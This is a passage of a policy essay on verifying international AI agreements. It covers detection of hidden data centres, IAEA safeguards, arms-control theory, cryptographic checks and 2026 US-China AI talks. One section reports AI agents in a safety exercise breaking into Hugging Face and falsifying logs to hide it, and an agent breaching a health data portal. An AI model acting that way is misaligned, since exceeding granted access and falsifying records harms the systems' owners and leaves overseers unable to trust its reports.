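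Analysts have to be careful not to count the same evidence twice. If a satellite image raised their suspicion from 5 to 30 percent and led them to request an inspection, they can't count the image again when they weigh what the inspectors find.

### A correct declaration and a complete one

All this assumes that the check covers the place where the violation happens. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will normally do so in the part of the system where detection is least likely. The chance of catching it is then roughly the chance of detection in that part.

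Suppose the checks have a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 20 percent chance at a hidden one. A violator who knows this would use a hidden site. If all 50 violators in the earlier example did so, 40 would escape detection. With the same false-alarm rate, a clean result would then lower the chance of a violation only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, even if the inspectors at the declared sites did their work perfectly.

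A declaration can therefore fail in two ways. It is incorrect if something in it is false, and incomplete if it leaves out something that the state had to declare. For the 100 MW site, Baker and colleagues' framework leads to four checks:

- whether the declared training runs took place as described
- whether each of them stayed below 10^26 operations
- whether the site did any large runs that its owner left out
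- whether the country has other sites that it left out

Inspectors at the site can work on the first three, but they need information about the rest of the country for the last. Searching for undeclared sites is still verification, because the state had a duty to declare them, though the search uses much the same information a government would gather without an agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that the search for hidden sites is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as thresholds drop. They cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site would have about 7,000 chips on the assumptions used here, or 10,000 on theirs, which allow only 1 kilowatt per chip. With 7,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take thirteen months, but a run of 10^25 would take only 40 days. A single site small enough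 to escape the classifier would therefore be of little use to a cheat under a threshold of 10^26, but quite attractive under one of 10^25. A cheat could also link ten such sites and reach 10^26 in 40 days.

Their explanation of why small sites are hard to find fits Bayes' rule well. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres but usually has large cooling equipment, often an array of towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If nearly every 10 MW data centre has one, seeing a tower on a small building multiplies the odds that it is a data centre by about 33. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and uses packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings also have, so seeing that equipment multiplies the odds by little more than two.

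In a wide search, most buildings that show even a strong sign of a data centre will be something else. If one small building in a thousand conceals a data centre, finding a cooling tower at a building raises the chance that it is one of them from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent. A second, independent sign nine times as common at data centres as at other buildings, perhaps a steady demand for electricity day and night, would raise it to about 23 percent. Analysts would have to narrow the list with several cheap methods before sending an inspector. They would also have to rule out other heavy users of electricity, such as cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

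The 10 MW figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure describes sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 71,000-chip site in this example, though they think the largest of these would be hard to hide.

Production records put some limit on how much could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for fourteen sites of 100 MW, although chips that researchers can't trace to an owner are not necessarily in secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also observe that if the parties track every new chip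 from the factory, they need to search for old hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins.

### What Iraq changed

Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with the problem that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it has gone to weapons. For about twenty years the agency concentrated on declared material at declared facilities and assessed each facility separately. It looked for undeclared production at those facilities, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

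In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that years of inspections at declared sites had not revealed. According to an IAEA record from that year, Britain's view was that Iraq had pursued an extensive programme over a considerable period and had tried to conceal it from the inspectors. The earlier inspections failed more because of the sites they left out than because of inaccurate measurements, since an inspector who correctly accounts for the fuel at one reactor learns very little about a workshop in another town.

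The first inspectors to search for the programme had little to guide them. According to an IAEA account, the press had speculated for some years about secret activities, but there was no hard information. National governments held whatever other information existed and passed on edited versions. The inspectors used these leads to look for a suspected programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges. They also had to find highly enriched reactor fuel that had been under safeguards before the war, because they feared Iraq had moved and hidden it.

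The agency already had the legal authority to look beyond what a state declared. Its standard agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and the negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state reported. After 1991 its governing board confirmed several times that inspectors should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told the board that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly. He said they needed outside information about where to look, including from national intelligence services, and would have to examine it critically.

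North Korea soon became a test case. Its first declaration did not match what inspectors found, and satellite images from a member state pointed to two undeclared sites that might explain the difference. The inspectors wanted to sample waste there to find out whether North Korea had secretly separated plutonium. In February 1993 the board demanded access, but North Korea did not provide it. In April, still without access to either site, the board found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

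In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol's aim, according to the agency, is to fill the gaps in what states report, so that inspectors can give much greater assurance that nothing is undeclared. States provide information about everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice, according to an IAEA factsheet, and can take environmental samples at other locations. They can use the wider information to judge where undeclared work might be, and the wider access to check.

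The agency's annual conclusions reflect the difference. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, which does not imply wrongdoing. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that the evaluation was still under way for 63 states, while the number with the broader conclusion remained at 75. Establishing that a declaration is complete can evidently take a long time, even when the state cooperates.

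The protocol is also voluntary. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. A state with something to hide has a reason to stay out, and it could likewise opt out of the wider search if an AI agreement made that search optional.

A search that finds no evidence of a violation can still be informative. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, inspectors found no signs that the country had restarted its nuclear programme. They acknowledged that they could not prove the programme's absence, but their agency was highly confident that Iraq had not restarted it, and the agency was right. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing was meaningful evidence because the inspectors had searched widely enough to have a good chance of detecting a restarted programme.

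Without access, even a government or agency with a lot of background knowledge may have no finding to report. In January 2026 the IAEA wrote to Iran about nuclear facilities for which it was receiving neither reports nor access. It warned that unless this changed, it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026).

### How the two fit together

The IAEA draws its conclusions from what states report, what its inspectors find, and other sources such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks the system works because the agency compares these sources. She examined 24 of the agency's tools that might be used for AI. One of the most feasible would be a public database of open information about AI models and hardware, which researchers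 could start without anyone's permission. A confidential list of all the hardware at each data centre would be harder to arrange because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

Combining inspections with outside estimates can reveal a problem that neither would reveal alone. Suppose outside analysts use sales records to estimate that a country has bought 500,000 AI chips, with an error of 10 percent either way. Under an agreement, the country declares 440,000 chips, and inspectors visit the declared sites and find every one of them. The inspectors alone would see no problem because all the declared chips are there, and analysts with only the sales estimate would have no declaration to compare it with.

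Together they leave a gap of about 60,000 chips, enough for a hidden site of 84 MW. Given the error in the sales estimate, the gap could be anywhere from 10,000 to 110,000 chips. Some of the missing chips may have broken, gone into storage or left the country. The gap would justify asking the country for an explanation, and perhaps looking for a site, but it would not prove a violation.

Monitoring gives a broader but less certain picture of the whole country than verification does. In this example, the inspectors have established that the country has at least 440,000 chips, and the sales records suggest that it has no more than about 550,000. The sales records also cover undeclared chips, which inspections of declared sites would miss.

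Verification can also improve the estimates that come from monitoring, as START's inspections did for American estimates of Russian forces. Suppose inspectors at the 100 MW site counted 65,000 chips instead of the estimated 71,000. Analysts would know that equipment there needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and could correct their estimates for similar buildings that no inspector had entered. They might also learn from the agreed checks that no run at the site had exceeded 10^26 operations. The agreement does not limit the site's size, so they would still have to rely on monitoring to find out whether the owner was about to double it.

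## Whether more information makes agreements easier to reach

Much of the case for verifying AI agreements rests on the idea that better information makes them easier to reach, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to fear secret cheating.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because they don't want to be inspected. An inspector who can see whether a base holds banned weapons may also see how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman agree that states fear cheating, but don't think this explains why limits are so rare, since a state can always show that it is complying by letting the other side in to look.

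### A floor and a ceiling on openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another watches it. The watching state can attack, build up its own forces or offer a deal, in which the first state doesn't arm and gets better terms in whatever the two are disputing. The deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay. Ignoring the discount they apply to future gains, this requires:

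chance that cheating ends the deal × reward for complying ≥ chance of getting the weapon × gain from having it − cost of trying

If a state cheats and the weapon works, everyone then knows about it and the deal ends, but a failed attempt ends the deal only if the watching state detects it.

Suppose one round of secret work has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 10 to the cheating state. The effort of the work subtracts 0.2, and the reward for complying is worth 2. Cheating then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8. To cancel that gain, the deal must end at least 40 percent of the time. Success would end it 10 percent of the time, so the watching state must catch one in three failed attempts to make up the other 30 percent. If the work were twice as likely to succeed and nothing else changed, it would have to catch seven in eight. These numbers are invented, but they show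 how quickly the need for information grows when a state can cheat faster.

The minimum chance of detection is a floor on how open the observed state has to be. There is also a ceiling, because everything the watching state learns may help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The observed state can foresee this and won't open up that far. An agreement that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if:

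transparency needed ≤ transparency tolerable

If one side needs more openness to verify compliance than the other can accept, no level of openness will satisfy both. They can still reach an agreement if satellites and spies provide enough information without inspections.

In the model, two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. They could then allow perfect monitoring, so the watching state would see any cheating at once and could respond as well as if there had been no deal. Neither side would lose any security by signing, and both would save the cost of arming.

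This result depends on generous assumptions, including that a state that complies never sets off an alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions much, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises. That could be a serious problem for AI agreements, because the detectors might produce many false alarms.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

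Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods by looking at what officials believed at the time. The first covers the effort to disarm Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and many American officials took this to mean it was hiding weapons. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam Hussein and his advisers discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had good reason to worry, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

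Most of the obstructed visits involved Saddam's palaces or his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Inspectors could hardly check either thoroughly without learning how to attack Saddam.

The second test covers the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it unnecessary to inspect them. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because a government could quickly call up civilians and convert civilian aircraft factories. Inspections could have solved this problem, since the Allies had used intrusive supervision in Germany with some success. But Britain feared that inspections would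 reveal how small its stocks of war material had become, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

The Cold War provides two comparisons. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, while SALT I succeeded a few years later, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer comparison because the two sides negotiated twice over the same weapons. In the first round, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In the second, it proposed inspections at only one production facility, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would learn enough. The Soviet Union decided inspections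 would be more embarrassing than dangerous, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

The evidence is fairly persuasive that this trade-off can prevent an agreement, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The arms races in the three periods account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the last two centuries. That figure includes spending in periods when the trade-off mattered, whether or not the trade-off caused it. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves. The recordings from Iraq are the best evidence because they show what the leaders said in private. The missile talks are strong evidence too, although the Soviet leadership changed between the two rounds.

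AMC Insights offers a different explanation. It found that nearly 40 percent of all arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this "a political choice". Some of these agreements may fit Coe and Vaynman's theory, since governments don't need inspections if they can already see enough, as was the case with the naval treaties. The ban on biological weapons fits less well, because governments signed it without verification even though violations are hard to see from outside. States evidently sometimes sign agreements that fall below the floor, though these may do little to reassure anyone.

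### Three ways that technology changes the trade-off

How a state collects information also affects how much it reveals. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) identifies three factors that determine whether a new technology makes an agreement more or less likely.

Better satellites widen the range of possible agreements because they let a state see more on its own, without the observed state having to grant new access. Vaynman therefore expects small, cheap satellites to make agreements more likely. Satellites can also reduce how much a state gives away through inspections, since declaring the location of a base reveals little if anyone can see it in a commercial photograph. For AI, better ways to estimate the size of data centres from outside should likewise make it easier to agree on limits on their size, though not on what the chips calculate.

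The second factor is what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over the information collected. The host can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, and can confiscate the inspector's notes. But it can't control where the inspector looks or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is better in this respect because the two sides can agree on its position and resolution. Drones are worse, since they can change course to photograph something else. To prove that a drone won't do so, its owner might have to reveal how it works, which could be a military secret.

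Vaynman thinks AI has the same problem to a greater degree. A state used to have a reasonable idea of which details it had to hide. If its rival uses AI to combine many sources, details that seem harmless may be revealing, and the state can't know which ones. Her examples of what AI could do are now dated, but this concern has become more serious as AI has improved.

The third factor is concealment. If a state gets better at hiding violations, its rival needs more access to be reassured, but if it gets better at hiding secrets unrelated to the agreement, it can let inspectors in at less risk. Vaynman suspects that most new methods of concealment will help hide both. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites and could use them to hide violations of SALT II. Members of Congress asked whether satellites would still be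 enough to verify the treaty.

Taking the three factors together, Vaynman expects that using AI for monitoring will make agreements less likely. This overall conclusion is less certain than her individual arguments because it depends on weighing effects that nobody has measured.

### Where AI data centres fall

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Observers need more information to recognise a violation when distinguishability is low, and states can safely reveal less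 when integration is high, because inspectors are more likely to see other valuable things.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Ships: agreements that rely on unilateral means | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: states considered limits but reached no agreement |

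Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right the "dead zone". They applied the scheme to 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 episodes because some technologies changed position over time. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, five are neutral and none counts against it.

That is an impressive score, but the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes. One treaty can also cover several technologies, so these are not 29 independent tests. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and for one of those, motor vehicles, they record no agreement but also no serious attempt at one.

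Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, even though Vaynman co-wrote both studies. In the early 1960s, American intelligence could identify the main Soviet launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Vaynman and Volpe think this change mattered independently of any improvement in satellites. If satellites made SALT I possible, governments seeking AI agreements should invest in better sensors, but if separating the missiles from the space rockets did, they might achieve more by keeping different kinds of computing in different places.

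Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their study, so placing AI data centres on the two scales takes some extrapolation. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but its military and civilian uses can involve the same chips in the same building, and the operator can switch between them by loading different software. It therefore scores about as low as possible on three of the four features that determine distinguishability. Integration is high, since one company's chips may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. A rule about how states use their data centres therefore seems to fall clearly in the dead zone.

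A limit on the total size of data centres would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict civilian computing. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the interwar period. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones but would have badly hurt their economies.

Chemical weapons inspections offer some encouragement. The chemical industry is everywhere, yet states accepted intrusive inspections, probably because the weapons had few military uses and inspectors could learn little about the rest of the armed forces. This suggests that a government could make AI inspections more tolerable by keeping its military computing out of the inspected sites. The agreement would then need another way to establish that nobody was doing forbidden training at military sites.

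Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are slightly more optimistic about military AI. They consider a total ban unworkable because AI is so widespread, but think states could prohibit particular uses if everyone understood what was banned and could check compliance.

### How the problems could feed each other

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks these problems are worse in AI because solving one can aggravate another. His example is an agreement between the United States and China meant to give both governments warning of large training runs. Each state would have to declare in advance any run above a certain number of operations on the chips that the agreement covers. Large runs would still be legal if the state declared them and let the other side monitor them.

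AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would keep records that they couldn't alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run secretariat would compare some of these records with chip inventories and other information, and could request access if something looked wrong. To find out whether a run was below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use the same facts to work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

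According to Daley, governments could then get caught in a loop:

1. A government fears what its rival could infer from the data, so it shares less.
2. The rival is less certain that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country point to this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive checks, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

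From the same data, better AI can detect more violations but can also extract more secrets. A government also has to consider what its rival might infer in ten years from data the rival stores today.

Daley shows how this could happen, but gives no evidence that each step is strong enough to sustain the next. In the second round of missile talks, by contrast, the United States asked for less access, the Soviet Union became less worried about spying, and both accepted some remaining uncertainty. So governments can escape the loop if they care enough about the agreement, which Daley makes a condition of his example. He accepts that a state that expects a permanent advantage from getting ahead would have little reason to warn its rivals.

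Daley proposes to slow the loop by designing checks for "filterability", meaning that they separate the answer about compliance from all other information. The missile sensor is an early example of this separation. Under his proposal, the inspected state should also be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. He wants designers to state exactly what each check can reveal and to test how much leaks when someone repeats the check or combines the answers with other sources.

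Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He thinks the work demonstrates a method but doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. He calls it a "conjecture" that checks on large AI data centres could be made filterable against such a state.

### What cryptography can and cannot hide

Some researchers think cryptography could remove most of the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct, while the other party sees only the result. The United States and China could check each other's compliance this way without giving up their secrets. If this worked perfectly, states could accept much more monitoring, but the minimum they need from each other would stay the same.

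Nuclear arms control has the same problem with warheads. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers because these are relatively easy to observe, while checking warheads directly would conflict with nuclear states' secrecy. Vaynman mentions research on zero-knowledge proofs, which could confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) also addresses how to verify warheads without exposing their design. Despite long interest in the problem, no treaty yet relies on such a method.

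Cryptography can also delay disclosure. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) propose that a state commit to a complete declaration of its sites and weapons at the start but reveal the sensitive parts one at a time, with inspectors checking each part as diplomacy progresses. The rival doesn't receive a full list of targets at the start, and the state can't change its declaration later. This could work for data centres too, although a state that completed the process would still have revealed everything.

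*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) makes clear that even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals whether the claim is true. A rival can learn a lot from several such answers. For example, a rival might know only that a country's largest training run used between 10^23 and 10^26 operations. If it could choose a new limit for each test, it could halve the remaining range each time on a logarithmic scale. After five answers, it would know the size of the run to within about 25 percent. An agreement can prevent this by fixing the limit and the number of tests.

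Sometimes a state wants to hide the same information that would prove its compliance, because revealing it would make the state vulnerable. Vaynman calls the trade-off between transparency and security "immutable" in such cases. In Daley's example, each government has to tell the other that it is about to start a large training run. Cryptography can't hide that fact, because disclosing it is the purpose of the agreement.

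Nor can cryptography prove that a state has declared all its sites, so someone would still have to look for any it left out.

The trade-off can return when a check finds something suspicious. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that would screen what people ask a country's AI systems and flag prohibited uses. It could report that it had found a violation without revealing anything else. But the accused country might deny the violation, and Scher and Thiergart think confirming the flagged material may be difficult without leaking sensitive information.

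For now, a trusted facility is more practical than a purely mathematical proof. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. It would use network taps and repeated calculations. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace the repeated calculations "if and when they become viable".

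The two states would then have to trust the facility, and the historical record is mixed. Governments feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and Japan pushed for especially strict confidentiality rules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the IAEA as reporting no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970, and no complaint about one from any government under safeguards. This is good evidence that an international body can handle secrets responsibly, although it is the agency's own account and successful spying might never have been discovered. The inspections in Iraq show that a powerful member state can misuse inspections when it has a strong reason to. A facility holding the secrets of American and Chinese AI companies would be an attractive target for both countries' intelligence services.

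Experiments could show how much these methods shrink the trade-off. One group of analysts would try to work out an AI company's secrets, such as its training schedule, from satellite images, power data, job advertisements and other outside sources. A second group would also get everything the verification system reports, and the difference between the two groups' results would show how much the system leaks. A third group would try to hide a forbidden training run from the same system. If the system caught the third group often enough while giving the second little advantage over the first, it could verify compliance without revealing too much, at least against opponents as skilled as these groups.

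Only governments can say how much leakage they would tolerate, and their demands on a rival don't reliably show it. The United States insisted on "anytime, anywhere" inspections until it considered what they would mean for its own factories. A government's willingness to install monitoring equipment in its own most sensitive data centres would be a better indication.

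## Which should come first for AI

In their 2026 talks about the dangers of AI, the United States and China have so far mostly discussed sharing information. Experts disagree about whether that is the right place to start. Some favour it because governments can do it now and it would show them what is worth regulating. Others want work on verification to start immediately because the tools will take years to build and a treaty might need them sooner. Sceptics think the rivalry between the two countries leaves little room for either, so each will have to depend mainly on its own intelligence services.

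### What the two governments have agreed

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026).

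Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would take place by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

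In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. The two sides had also agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But he warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

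The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details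 of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent told CNBC the same day that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

| Element | What it does | How the other side could check |
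|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Shares information | No agreed way to check an alert or find an unreported incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Shares information about methods | Nothing to check unless a government promises to use them |
| Humans in military decisions | States a commitment, but not in writing | Neither government has announced a method |
| "Joint guardrails" | Could become a commitment | Depends on rules that don't exist yet |

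None of these elements limits how powerful an AI system either country may develop. The military understanding is the closest to a commitment, but its meaning is unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing it both as a rule that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as a rule that no "major military operation" may begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then chose the targets by itself, that would break the first rule but might comply with the second.

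TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would also have to decide how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An outside observer would find it very hard to distinguish an officer who considers each recommendation from one who approves them all without reading them.

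### Starting with information

An incident channel could be useful even if neither side promises to limit anything. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason to send an alert.

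If American AI agents accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might reasonably suspect American intelligence. A prompt alert would offer them another explanation, and perhaps technical details to help them stop the attack.

They would have few ways to check what Washington told them. The hospital's records might confirm when the attack started and what the agents did, but not whether anyone had ordered it. A government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. Even an honest government could be wrong, because agents may hide what they did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do this by falsifying logs.

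Both governments would also need to know about an incident before they could report it. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, think this is the more urgent problem. They say in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information such a channel would need.

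In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations. So the US government might have nothing to share with China until a company volunteered information or a victim complained.

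China has more authority over its companies but has divided that authority among several agencies. Its internet regulator recently began requiring safety tests and safeguards against loss of control, but some government bodies lack the technical skill to assess the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin say many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or inspect its internal records.

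The FRONTIER Act, one of the stalled American bills, shows what a reporting duty might look like. Introduced in July 2026, it would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss the bill in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A second bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover models that demonstrate, unprompted, the ability to substantially speed up or automate AI research.

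These reports would help even if the United States never signed an agreement with China. They would also make an agreement easier to write, because the two governments would have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo expects them to set up domestic reporting first and then agree on a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

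Better information could also prevent governments from regulating the wrong thing. Fist and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that automate AI research. If governments ever need to slow that work, the Institute proposes that they specify a level of automation at which the risks become severe. Companies that passed that level would have incentives to move resources into safer work. But much of the best evidence on automation is held inside the companies, so anyone setting the level now would be partly guessing.

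The Institute therefore wants companies to publish more about how they make progress and how far they have automated their research. It thinks that sharing industry-wide technical measures would do little to change the balance between the United States and China, because most leading companies in both countries probably know them already, though it makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. It would limit legal duties to risk management and opposes laws that would force companies to publish this scientific information. But without such laws, a company could leave out whatever was most embarrassing or commercially valuable.

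In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to build shared understanding more widely. Its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Their reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The reports could help governments agree on what the risks are, which they would need to do before they could agree on a rule. But the panel does not inspect data centres or judge whether a country has kept a promise, so its reports would not reassure China, for example, that an American company had stopped a particular training run.

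### Preparing before there is a rule

On 28 July 2026, people from the major AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support work on tools that would help humanity control the pace of automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the signatories as leading figures from all the major developers, while the Institute for Progress describes them only as AI company employees. The letter was a request for governments to prepare and didn't commit the US or China to a limit.

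Two months later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments about how the companies would manage the risks of their own systems. The companies agreed to find and fix safety problems, and the accord also provides for outside auditors. But Lee and Hedlin observe that it doesn't require companies to report to regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. It also seems to expect companies to do most of the safety testing themselves. Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, which would make it harder for a company to select a lenient one.

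The letter asks for tools to support commitments that governments have not made, while outsiders would have trouble checking the commitments already in the accord. The Institute for Progress lists transparency and verification separately among its seven areas of policy. Transparency would give the US government and the public a better view of what companies are doing, while verification would develop technology for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". Publishing more about American research could help Congress a great deal without giving Beijing any way to check that the account is true.

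The Institute isn't sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm. But it thinks its preferred way of slowing research will be impossible without preparation, so it looks for early steps that cost little or would help even if the danger never arrives. On this view, research on verification is worth paying for because it keeps the option of a treaty open, and a government can fund a prototype without deciding whether it will ever sign.

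Timing is another reason. The most optimistic estimate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board heard for producing verification hardware at scale was two years, but only about four months passed between the July reports of planned talks and Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails". Politicians may therefore want an agreement well before engineers can give them a way to check it. They would then have to wait, accept more intrusive inspections or sign something they could not verify.

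Building tools before governments have chosen a rule also carries a risk. Amodo gives three examples of claims that a verifier might check:

- a set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones
- the model in use is the one that passed certain safety tests
- a training run is using the agreed code and data

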